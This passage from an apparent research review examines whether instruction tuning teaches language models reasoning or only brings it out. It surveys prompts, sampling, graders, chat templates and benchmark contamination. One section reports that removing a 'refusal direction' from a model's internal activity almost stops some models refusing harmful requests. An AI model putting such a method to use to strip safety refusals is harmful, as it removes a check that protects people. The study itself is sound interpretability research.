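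Liu, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *LogiCoT*, tested LLaMA-7B before and after tuning. They had GPT-4 write explanations for problems from five logic and science datasets and tuned the model on the resulting 68,983 examples. Its average on eight logic tests rose from 22.8% to 40.7%. The paper gives the base model's average as 20.2%, but the eight scores it reports average 22.8%. The last column of the table below shows whether the tuning data included training questions from the same dataset as the test.

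| Test | Guessing | LLaMA-7B | After LogiCoT | Same dataset in tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor | 25 | 15.8 | 57.6 | yes |
| LogiQA 2.0 | 25 | 18.0 | 50.3 | yes, an earlier Chinese version |
| TaxiNLI | 33 | 37.4 | 58.1 | no |
| HELP | 33 | 25.2 | 35.4 | no |
| ConTRoL | 33 | 32.4 | 35.7 | no |
| AR-LSAT | 20 | 13.9 | 17.0 | no |

Format is part of the explanation here too, since the grader read only the first token of the output and the base model scored below guessing on most of the tests. But the tuned model scored far above guessing on ReClor and LogiQA, and learning to name an option could not explain that by itself. Tuning either taught LLaMA-7B something about these exam questions or brought out an ability that the test without examples had hidden. Liu and colleagues did not try the base model with worked examples, which might have helped settle the question. Of the four tests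 from new datasets in the table, the tuned model scored well above guessing only on TaxiNLI, so whatever it gained did not carry over to logic in general.

Liu and colleagues also removed one type of training data at a time, which helps separate the effects of format and reasoning. The tuned model scored 43.3% on MMLU, compared with 31.8% for the base model. Without the 5,606 multiple-choice examples, which made up 8% of the training data, the tuned model scored 30.9%. Most of the MMLU gain therefore depended on practice with multiple-choice questions. On the logic tests, removing chains of inference caused the largest loss, lowering the average from 40.7% to 30.8%. This is modest evidence that the model learned from the reasoning itself.

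### Style settles early, accuracy keeps rising

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested LIMA's claim on problems with checkable answers. They tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples, up to 7,500 for GSM8K. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If $b$ were 10, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.26. The rule can hold only over a limited range, since it gives 0% accuracy for no examples and more than 100% for enough of them. Larger models gained more from additional data, and the better base models still scored higher.

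They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 examples from GSM8K's training set. The LIMA-tuned model answered 14.7% of the GSM8K test questions correctly, and the GSM8K-tuned model 46.5%. Using LIMA's own judging prompt, GPT-4o rated the LIMA-tuned model's answer better on 84.4% of the questions and the GSM8K-tuned model's on 0.24%. This is a serious problem for the original evidence, because a model can do better on the kind of preference ratings LIMA relied on while being much worse at mathematics.

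Raghavendra and colleagues then had GPT-4o label the mistakes in wrong answers. Formatting errors dropped after the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. The continued fall in reasoning errors is a stronger result than the correlations on GSM8K, where the total number of mistakes followed reasoning errors slightly more closely than formatting errors ($r^2$ of 0.98 against 0.93). That difference means little because there were only four stages of training to compare.

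The result from Raghavendra and colleagues refutes the claim that a handful of examples is enough for every task. It does not show whether the models learned to solve new problems or became more reliable at problems they could already solve sometimes. The researchers allow for both when they write that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". Repeated sampling from the base model would have helped to distinguish the two. The training and test problems also came from the same collection, so the gains may be specific to school arithmetic.

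Another of their experiments looks more like elicitation. They wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama-3-8B's training data ended. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly, and a version tuned to answer questions in several steps answered 32%. The tuning data contained no later news, so the improvement must have come from better guesses or better use of information the model already contained.

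### Tests of the hypothesis in 2025 and 2026

*LIMO* (2025) applied the "less is more" argument to competition mathematics. It proposes that a few hundred carefully chosen solutions can elicit reasoning at that level, but only if the base model saw enough mathematics in pretraining and has room to write long solutions. Because these solutions contain detailed mathematical reasoning, unlike LIMA's examples, the hypothesis is compatible with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that 1,000 general examples did little to improve GSM8K scores.

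Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, think the dispute has lasted because nobody defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". They propose measuring how much information someone has to add to a model. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, the complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with the model's help:

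$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \left\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\right\}$$

The program can contain a prompt, a set of tuning examples or some added parameters. The hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one when the program can use a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so the researchers look for short programs that work. They use the model itself to compress any text in these programs. A token with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with a probability of 50% takes one bit and one with a probability of 0.1% takes about ten.

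With a bare prompt, the pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough to raise Olmo 3 32B, an open model, to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. This supports the view that, for most GSM8K problems, tuning brings out reasoning the model already has. It is also compatible with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding, since the last few points may take far more data than the first forty.

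The results for the smaller SmolLM3 fit the elicitation view less well. The researchers' best score with its pretrained version was 58.4%, which required a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model. The developers' post-trained version reached 82.8%. That version had trained on GSM8K's training problems, among much other data, so the 24-point difference could reflect both general skill and practice for this test.

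A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues counted knowledge as superficial only if retraining a model's output layer could bring it out, and by that standard GSM8K needed more than superficial knowledge. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also reply to this study, arguing that other methods reach higher scores with shorter programs and that there is no reason to count only what the output layer can read. The objection is fair, but their own definition has a weakness because it counts a program's length and not its running time. A short program could contain the rules of a game and an instruction to practise for a year. Most people would say the practice taught the player something, but the definition would count the change as superficial. The same difficulty arises in the dispute over reinforcement learning, where a short grading program can drive a long period of training.

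Other studies look inside the models. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) compares a base model with a "thinking" model, one trained to write long reasoning before it answers. It divides the difference between them into two parts. One is a set of directions in the base model's internal activity, each of which produces a type of reasoning step when the researchers add it. The other is a classifier, taken from the thinking model, that decides when to use each direction. The base model writes the solution with this guidance, and the closer its score is to the thinking model's, the better the two parts account for the difference. The conclusion, given in the title, supports the view that tuning brings out the individual steps rather than teaching them. But choosing the right step at the right time is a large part of solving a hard problem, so a model that learns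 this has learned more than a format.

*Represented but misread* (November 2026) finds partial support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. It uses probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a network's internal states. At the positions of the text being judged, probes trained on a base model also worked on its post-trained version, and vice versa, wherever the researchers could test this properly. From the middle layers onwards, the researchers could swap the two models' internal states for that text without changing the judgement. At the position where the model gives its answer, however, post-training reduced the available information in some models, including Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 Think. In those models, post-training left the representation of the text largely intact but changed how the model used it to answer.

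## 2024–2026: how prompts, sampling and graders change the comparison

Most early comparisons gave a base model and its tuned version one attempt at each question. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, allowed 20 attempts and found that the base model often did better. They tested 16 models in eight pairs, from Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B to Kimi-K2, a model with a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. The scores are pass@20, so a problem counts as solved if any of the 20 answers is right. These are the results on GSM8K, in per cent:

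| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 90.1 |
| Llama3-3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
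| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

With eight examples in the prompt, the base model scores higher in four pairs and the tuned model in the other four. Without examples, the tuned Llama3-70B scores 32.7 points below its base model, and four other tuned models score 27 to 31 points below theirs. Munjal and colleagues suggest that tuned models rely on particular prompting patterns rather than on their own reasoning.

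The low scores probably have more to do with the form of the answers than with poor reasoning. The tuned Kimi-K2 solved only 67.6% of these school problems but 94.2% of the competition problems in MATH-500. The smallest tuned model, Qwen3-0.6B, beat all seven larger ones. The tuned models had to return their steps and a short answer in JSON, a format for structured data. If a model wrote "18 dollars" where the answer key had "18", a strict comparison would mark it wrong, and worked examples with bare numbers would prevent the mismatch. This is a guess, since Munjal and colleagues checked answers by hand only on MATH-500. For the base models, they used a small language model to extract the first final answer from each output, which is probably less strict.

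### Two ways of making 20 attempts

The two groups of models also made their attempts differently. The base models used chain-of-thought decoding, which starts each attempt with a different first token. The tuned models used ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature is a setting $T$ that changes the probability $p_i$ of each possible next token to

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

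A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.05, the software raises every probability to the 20th power. Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 50% and 40%. The first starts out 1.25 times as probable as the second and becomes $1.25^{20}$, or about 87, times as probable. It will then be sampled about 99% of the time. Unless two tokens are almost tied, a tuned model's 20 attempts will be nearly identical.

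This matters a great deal for pass@20, since repeating the same answer cannot raise the score:

| Success rate of one try | Pass@20, independent tries | Pass@20, identical tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.2% | 1% |
| 5% | 64.2% | 5% |
| 10% | 87.8% | 10% |
| 30% | 99.9% | 30% |

With 20 independent tries per problem, success rates of 10% and 30% become 87.8% and 99.9%, so a model that is three times as reliable on a single try appears only 12 points better. On harder problems the measure can exaggerate a gap, such as the one between 1% and 5%. If the weaker model varies its attempts while the stronger one repeats itself, the weaker model can score higher, at 87.8% to 30%. The attempts in chain-of-thought decoding are not independent samples, so these figures don't apply exactly to the study, but the bias is in the same direction.

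Munjal and colleagues sampled base and tuned models differently and leave a comparison with the same sampling to future work. Wang and Zhou's earlier results for Mistral-7B on GSM8K suggest how much this could matter. The tuned model led by 21 points when both models used greedy decoding and by 13 when both used chain-of-thought decoding. The lead would have been 6 points if the base model had used chain-of-thought decoding and the tuned model greedy decoding, a setup close to that of Munjal and colleagues.

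The study is therefore weak evidence that base models reason better than tuned ones, but good evidence that large base models can produce a correct answer to nearly every GSM8K problem within 20 varied attempts, even without examples in the prompt.

The tuned models' higher scores on MATH-500 are more convincing than results favoring the base models, because only the base models had the benefit of varied attempts. The tuned Llama3-3B solved 67.2% of the problems and its base model 29.0%. For SmolLM-3B, the tuned version scored 86.2% and the base model 72.0%.

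### Clinical calculations

Munjal and colleagues also used MedCalc, a set of about 1,000 clinical calculations, to test whether the benefits of tuning carry over to another field. Without examples in the prompt, the base model scored higher in six of the eight pairs. Its largest leads were with Llama3-3B (33.1 points) and SmolLM-3B (22.6 points).

Those two leads are doubtful. The two base models come from different developers, yet their scores are identical in six of MedCalc's seven categories and differ by less than a point in the seventh. A copying error in the table seems more likely than a coincidence. Elsewhere, the base Qwen3-0.6B with one example has the same scores in all seven categories as the base Qwen3-8B with none. Without the two doubtful pairs, the base models lead in four of the remaining six, and their average lead across all six is 4.6 points.

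The pattern across categories suggests that varied guessing accounts for some of the base models' remaining lead. The base model won every pair in the risk and diagnosis categories, while the tuned model won three of the six laboratory pairs that look sound. Risk and diagnosis calculations usually add up points to a small whole number, so 20 different attempts can cover many of the possible totals. Laboratory formulas usually give a decimal, which is much harder to guess. The base Qwen3-0.6B scored 93.3% on diagnosis and 30.3% on laboratory values.

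### When two graders disagree

For MATH-500, Munjal and colleagues marked the same outputs with two programs, a standard grader and Math-Verify, a package from Hugging Face that compares mathematical expressions. These are the tuned models' leads over their base models, in percentage points:

| Model | Standard grader | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +3.0 | +5.2 |
| SmolLM-3B | +14.2 | +11.6 |
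| Llama3-3B | +38.2 | +30.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −12.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | −10.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama3-70B | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +5.4 | +3.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

The tuned Qwen3-14B trails its base model by 54 questions under the standard grader and by four under Math-Verify. Switching to Math-Verify raised the tuned model's score from 78.0% to 84.4% and lowered the base model's from 88.8% to 85.2%. It also lowered the tuned DeepSeek-V3.1's score by almost 6 points, so Math-Verify isn't simply more lenient.

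Both programs make mistakes. In the hand check, Math-Verify rejected a correct fraction because the model had used the typesetting command for a larger fraction, and both programs rejected "C" because the reference answer was "(C)". The two 3-billion-parameter models show gains with either grader, but the apparent losses for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B depend on which grader is used.

Munjal and colleagues also tested models on Math-Perturb Hard, a set of 279 competition problems that its makers altered so that the familiar solution no longer works. With the standard grader, the tuned Qwen3-14B's score fell from 78.0% on MATH-500 to 39.8% on Math-Perturb Hard. With Math-Verify, it fell less, from 84.4% to 68.1%. They interpret such drops as a sign that the gains from tuning are brittle, but they report these scores only for tuned models, so the base models may have fallen just as far.

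Better answer formatting can also look like better ability when the model hasn't been retrained. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) re-examined a method that uses a small network to select which of a model's layers to skip or repeat for each question. They traced its reported gain to repairs in the format of the answers. In their tests, where the prompt already fixed the format, the network's first choice was to run the model as usual.

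### A prompt that suits base models

Developers of base models need to know which version will make the best chat model before they tune it. Luan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *BOSE*, found that the usual tests predict this poorly. They saved versions of their own models, with about 1 billion and 2 billion parameters, at many points in pretraining. Scores on several mathematics tests rose and fell almost at random as training continued.

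Rankings of finished models were unreliable as well. With an ordinary instruction as the prompt, the base Llama-3.1-70B scored 17.7% on CMath, a Chinese set of primary-school problems, and the base Llama-3.1-8B scored 20.6%. To measure how well two rankings agree, Luan and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation:

$$\tau = \frac{4P}{n(n-1)} - 1$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $P$ is the number of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings. Six Llama models make 15 pairs. On CMath, 11 of them had the same order in the base and tuned rankings, giving a correlation of 0.467. Two random rankings would match on about half the pairs, giving a correlation near zero.

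Their remedy for problems with written solutions has three parts. The prompt contains a few solved examples. It drops the usual instructions in favour of a plain layout, with "Problem:" before each question and "Solution:" before each answer. The software then stops the model as soon as it writes "Problem:" again, which prevents it from continuing with a new question. These are average scores on six tests, five of mathematics and one of logic:

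| Base model | Instruction | Instruction and examples | Plain layout | Plain layout and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 | 12.1 | 15.8 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.5 | 12.9 | 25.6 | 49.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 7.0 | 23.0 | 23.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.5 | 36.0 | 46.4 | 60.5 |

For the Llama and Gemma models, changing the prompt made more difference than most of the 2023 tuning experiments did. With a different prompt, Llama-3.1-70B's score on CMath rose from 17.7% to 76.1%. Qwen2.5-72B did nearly as well without the change, probably because its pretraining included questions with answers. Luan and colleagues write that examples always improved results under the same layout, but adding them to the instruction lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average by 22 points. That layout has no label separating one problem from the next, so the model may have continued into further problems.

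The researchers also had GPT-4o judge Llama-3.1-8B's outputs regardless of format, to check whether the new prompt only made answers easier for the grader to find. On CMath, GPT-4o accepted 22.7% of the answers produced with the original instruction and 53.9% of those produced with the new prompt, close to the ordinary grader's 20.6% and 53.5%. Most of the original failures therefore came from the model not answering the question, which a better grader could not have fixed.

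For multiple-choice tests, Luan and colleagues remove the list of lettered options. They attach the text of each option to the question and choose the one with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. For an option with $m$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p\left(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}\right)\right)$$

where the preceding tokens include the question. The model compares "The capital of China is Beijing" with "The capital of China is Shanghai", which are sentences it could meet in ordinary text, and doesn't need to know what "Answer: A" means. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation between MMLU score and length of training rose from 0.637 to 0.845.

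Over the six open-ended tests, the new prompt raised the average correlation between base and tuned Llama rankings from 0.412 to 0.778. High agreement is fairly easy to reach here, because the six models range from 1 to 70 billion parameters and any sensible measure should rank the large ones first. Luan and colleagues also tuned 16 of their own saved models with the same data. For these models, the average correlation rose only from 0.073 to 0.261, which means the base and tuned rankings put 63% of pairs in the same order, up from 54%. On Minerva Math, a harder test, scores during pretraining became less steady under the new method, perhaps because such small models solve too few of the problems for a trend to appear.

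The method also assumes that a better base model becomes a better tuned model. If that is sometimes false, a test that makes the two rankings agree obscures the exceptions. But the new prompt is clearly a better way to find out what a base model can do than an instruction the model has never learned to follow.

### Knowledge about populations

Tuned models do better on a benchmark from November 2025 that avoids several of the problems in Munjal and colleagues' design. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) asked models questions about the American population, such as whether a person of a given age, sex and income has diabetes. They took the correct answer, a probability, from large national surveys. They listed the possible answers under letters, recorded the probability the model gave each letter, rescaled these to add up to 100% and averaged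 over different orders of the options. The models generated no text, so the test needed no repeated attempts and no program to extract answers.

The score depends on the average distance $D$ between the model's probabilities and the real ones:

$$S = 100 \times \max\left(1 - \frac{D}{D_0},\, 0\right)$$

$D_0$ is the distance for a simple guess that uses no details about the person. A perfect match scores 100, and anything no better than that guess scores 0.

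Plečko and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek 7B on 94 tasks. In every family, the tuned version matched or beat its base model overall, although the tuned DeepSeek and Gemma models did worse on some tasks. All the scores were low, with the best tuned model averaging 17 out of 100, and the researchers say tuning made no substantial difference.

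These results don't contradict those of Munjal and colleagues, since the two studies measured different things. The population questions test knowledge of statistics and need little reasoning. They also had lettered options and no solved examples, a format that Luan and colleagues found unsuitable for weak base models. On several tasks, tuning raised the score from zero, which may only mean that the tuned model had learned how to use the lettered options.

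### Chat templates

Input to a tuned model should usually follow a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers showing where the user's message begins and ends and where the model's answer should start. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide explains that software converts a conversation into one sequence of tokens, and that the markers can differ even between models tuned from the same base model. A template can also affect reasoning more directly, as in an example from Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us*, where it starts the answer with an empty reasoning section, as if the model had already finished thinking.

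Testers have to decide whether to use the template for the tuned model, the base model, both or neither. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) includes all four combinations for several pairs. These are MATH-500 scores with greedy decoding:

| Model | Base, no template | Base, template | Tuned, no template | Tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6 | 40.0 | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2 | 50.6 | 83.6 | 82.2 |
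| Qwen3-4B | 68.0 | 37.6 | 58.4 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.8 | 67.2 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | – | 43.6 | 38.8 |

Tuning appears to add 5 points to Qwen2.5-7B's score when neither version uses the template and 32 points when both do. For Qwen3-4B, the apparent effect changes from a loss of 10 points without the template to a gain of 27 with it. The tuned Qwen3 models can write very long reasoning, so a limit on answer length might explain why they scored below their base models without the template.

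By contrast, tuning seems to add 42 points to Llama-3.1-8B because the base model solves almost no problems when given only the question. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that, under one common prompt, 94% of the base model's outputs had no answer that a program could extract. With worked examples, it solved 18% of MATH-500, which would reduce the gap by more than a third.

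In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same split between model families. They gave 500 MATH questions to six base models and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each output answered the question or just continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a suitable template, while the Qwen2.5 models always answered even without one.

Changing only the prompt can shift the untuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by tens of percentage points. Liu, Chen and colleagues measured 69.0% with the bare question, 61.6% with four solved examples, 50.6% with Qwen's chat template and 0.0% with the template DeepSeek had used to train R1-Zero. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that putting one solved problem in the prompt raised the same model's score from 51.0% to 75.4%.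 It also notes that up to about 20% of the model's responses on this test ended in repeated text, which can stop it from reaching a final answer.

A template can interact with the limit on answer length. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) tested factual questions with and without extra documents in the prompt, so its results are weak evidence about reasoning, but the mechanism is general. The template raised a Llama 3 model's accuracy from 14.6% to 67.5% with no documents, but lowered it from 67.9% to 35.2% with 14 documents. With the template and a higher length limit, accuracy was 77.7% without documents and 80.8% with them, and most of the documents' apparent effect disappeared.

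### Conditions for a fair comparison

No prompt is neutral between base and tuned models. *LLM DNA* (2025), which traces how models descend from one another, argues that leaving out the chat template is fairer because both models then receive the same input. That is fair for Qwen2.5-7B, whose tuned version does no worse without the template. It would be unfair to a tuned model that depends on the template's markers, and the bare question is clearly unfair to the base Llama-3.1-8B.

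A better design tests both models with and without the template. *As a Language Model* (2026) does this to separate the effect of the changed parameters from that of the format. Sometimes the template doesn't affect which model scores higher. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) compared base and tuned Qwen2.5 models on how well their preferences between answers matched a reference ranking. The template changed some scores considerably, but the tuned model scored higher at every model size in both formats.

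For reasoning tests, the base model should get solved examples and a rule for when to stop generating. Testers who want to use each model's best prompt should choose it on questions outside the test set, because taking the highest of several test scores favours the model whose scores vary most between prompts.

Both models need the same sampling method, the same number of attempts and enough tokens to finish their answers. The results should include both pass@1, averaged over many samples, and pass@20. One grader should mark all the answers, using the same extraction step for both models, and someone should read a sample of each model's rejected answers. If a different grader reverses the ranking, the test has not established which model is better.

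The test should leave both models room to improve, and neither should have been trained on its questions. Testers should publish the result for every question so that others can count how often the two models' results differ.

Munjal and colleagues could meet the most important of these conditions by also running the tuned models with chain-of-thought decoding and the base models with ordinary sampling. If the base models still led on GSM8K without examples in the prompt, and the same program extracted all the answers, the result would seriously challenge the usual view of tuning.

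## 2024–2026: base models already trained on questions and solutions

The pretraining data for OPT and the first LLaMA models contained questions and answers only where web pages, books and forums happened to include them. Developers of many later base models deliberately added instruction data, machine-written answers and worked solutions. "Base model" still means a model that has had no separate tuning stage, but these later models may learn during pretraining some of what Alpaca and Vicuna learned from tuning. Comparing such a model with its tuned version measures only what the later training added.

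### What a recent base model has read

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training data of its Olmo models, so anyone can check what went into them. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe three stages of training for the base models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters:

| Stage | Tokens | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | up to 5.9 trillion | web pages, academic PDFs and other common sources |
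| Mid-training | 100 billion | mathematics, code, questions and answers, instruction data, reasoning traces |
| Long-context training | 50 or 100 billion | long documents, many of them scientific PDFs |

Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and reasoning traces (the long working of "thinking" models) in mid-training to prepare the model for later tuning. Data from the Flan collection makes up 5.0% of the mix, and the tuning set of Tulu 3, a successor to Tülu, makes up another 1.1%. Together they total about 6 billion tokens, three times as many as Iyer and colleagues used to turn OPT into OPT-IML. Ettinger and colleagues also compared candidate mixes by how well a model did after tuning, so they chose the base model's data partly for its effect on the tuned model.

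The practice is older than Olmo 3. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) traces it to late 2023, when developers' technical reports began to mention it. Qwen 1.5 and OLMo 1.7 included instruction data in pretraining, and the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by testing mixtures on benchmarks.

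For Olmo, this training weakens the objection that a base model's output may not be an attempt at a correct answer, though the objection remains strong for OPT and LLaMA. Chan and colleagues think it fair to judge tuned models by correctness because the answers in tuning data always fulfill the request. By that reasoning, it should also be partly fair to judge a base model this way if it has read billions of tokens of such answers. The deliberate mistakes they found in training text come from OLMo 2's main pretraining corpus. Its mid-training collection also included 17 billion tokens of FLAN data and 10.7 billion of mathematics, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). Deliberate mistakes should be much rarer in that collection.

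### Refusals before tuning

If a base model has picked up an assistant's habits, some should show outside benchmarks, including easily recognised ones such as refusing harmful requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and their chat-tuned versions, and counted as refusals any answers that opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average and the tuned models 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

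One possible cause is that ChatGPT's answers have been spreading across the web since November 2022, and newer base models have been trained on them. Commenters on the post suggested other causes. Alibaba trained Qwen2 on instruction data and on text written by earlier Qwen models, and may have done something similar for Qwen 1.5, one of the three models in the test. Google removed unsafe text from the pretraining data of Gemma 2, another of the three, which could leave a refusal as the most likely continuation.

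None of these causes fits the third model, LLaMA-7B, well. The web pages it was trained on date from before ChatGPT, yet it also refused about half of the harmful requests. Pythia-12B, whose training text is older still, refused 13%. After seeing the LLaMA result, a commenter who had favoured filtering withdrew that explanation. Another pointed out that the prompts label the speakers "user" and "assistant", and that assistants in ordinary writing often refuse harmful orders, while a "henchman" would not. Pythia's behaviour supports this, since it refused every harmful request when the prompt opened with Vicuna's description of a helpful and polite assistant, though often by claiming not to understand the request.

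The label can explain why an old base model refuses at all, but the newer ones refuse differently. Many refusals by the untuned Qwen and Gemma models read like a chatbot's, while LLaMA's were short and blunt. Kissane and colleagues averaged each model's internal activity separately over 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions, and took the difference as a "refusal direction". Removing this direction almost stopped the untuned Qwen and Gemma models from refusing. It also worked on Vicuna, but not on untuned LLaMA. So chat tuning seems to have strengthened a mechanism that Qwen and Gemma already had, and to have given LLaMA a partly new one. This evidence is suggestive at most, because it comes from three models, one of them much less coherent than the others.

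### The same task training for every model

A base model trained on benchmark-style questions will outscore one that was not, even if it has never seen a question from the test itself. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task, and they regard it as legitimate, unlike training on the test questions themselves. Because nobody can remove the effect of this training from a finished model, they trained every model further on benchmark-style questions.

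They took 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. They then tuned all of them on the same data. For multiple-choice tests they used about 100,000 questions from benchmarks other than MMLU, and for mathematics about 600,000 problems with solutions. Because the models differ in size, the researchers estimated each one's pretraining computation $C$ from its parameters and tokens, and fitted

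$$A = r + \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + \varepsilon$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $r$ is the score from guessing, $c_e$ marks the amount of computation below which models only guess, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. These are the leads in percentage points:

| Test | Before the shared tuning | After it |
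|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.1 | about 0 |
| MMLU | 7.3 | about 0 |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 1.5 | about 0 |
| GPQA (science) | 1.4 | about 0 |

After tuning, the leads on MMLU Pro and the hardest MATH problems were still statistically significant, but the lead on BBH was not. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the tuning questions had four. When the researchers reduced MMLU Pro to four options, the lead after tuning fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. They suspect that the lead on MATH remained because their tuning data had much less typeset mathematics, but they did not test this.

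Tuning only the older models for one pass through the data raised their scores by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' original leads.

On MMLU, the newer models' advantage came almost entirely from handling lettered options better. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored each model by the probability it gave to the text of each answer, the lead fell from 6.8 points to 0.8. HellaSwag and the ARC science questions are normally scored by the text of the answers, and old and new models were level on them. With lettered options, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points.

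There is no such test for GSM8K, where a model has to write a solution. The shared tuning may have taught the older models the expected form of an answer, or it may have taught them to solve word problems, which newer models had learned earlier from similar data. If it taught them to solve word problems, the newer models' 19-point lead was a real difference in ability, and the study shows only that removing it took little training. After the tuning, models with more pretraining computation still did better.

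Some of the apparent effect of model size also came from a lack of practice. Before tuning, older models scored above chance on MMLU only if their training had used at least about 10²² operations, roughly the amount used for Pythia 6.9B. After tuning on 64,000 practice questions, the threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the level of Pythia 410M.

The same pattern appeared in 36 instruction-tuned and chat-tuned models, including Vicuna. Newer models scored 6.3 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 15.4 points higher on GSM8K, but these leads disappeared after all the models received the same tuning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the developers of Alpaca and Vicuna aimed for answers that people prefer, while later developers also aimed for benchmark scores. This fits how the Alpaca and Vicuna teams presented their models in 2023.

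These results have limited bearing on OPT and LLaMA, because all the LLaMA models fall in the older group and the study did not test OPT or BLOOM. LLaMA's lead may have come partly from training on questions and answers, since its corpus included Stack Exchange. But OPT-175B got plenty of such training when it was tuned into OPT-IML, and that only brought it level with untuned LLaMA-13B on MMLU. LLaMA also stayed ahead when Wang and colleagues tuned both models on the same data, though at that size LLaMA had the larger pretraining budget. A lack of such training is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for OPT's low scores.

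### GSM1k: new problems of the same kind

Models may have trained on the test problems themselves, as well as on similar ones. To check for this, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write a new set of problems, GSM1k, to match GSM8K. In one of them, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to make a $24 profit, so he has to earn $4 a share and sell at $44.

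GSM1k's writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and could not use language models. A second person solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded problems where the two answers differed. They kept 1,205 of 2,108 problems. People asked to pick the GSM1k problem from a group of five were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, so GSM1k is no harder.

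Some models nonetheless scored up to 8 points lower on it. The Phi and Mistral families dropped at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, did not. For a model scoring around 50%, the standard error of the difference between the two tests is about 2 points, so many of the smaller drops could be due to chance.

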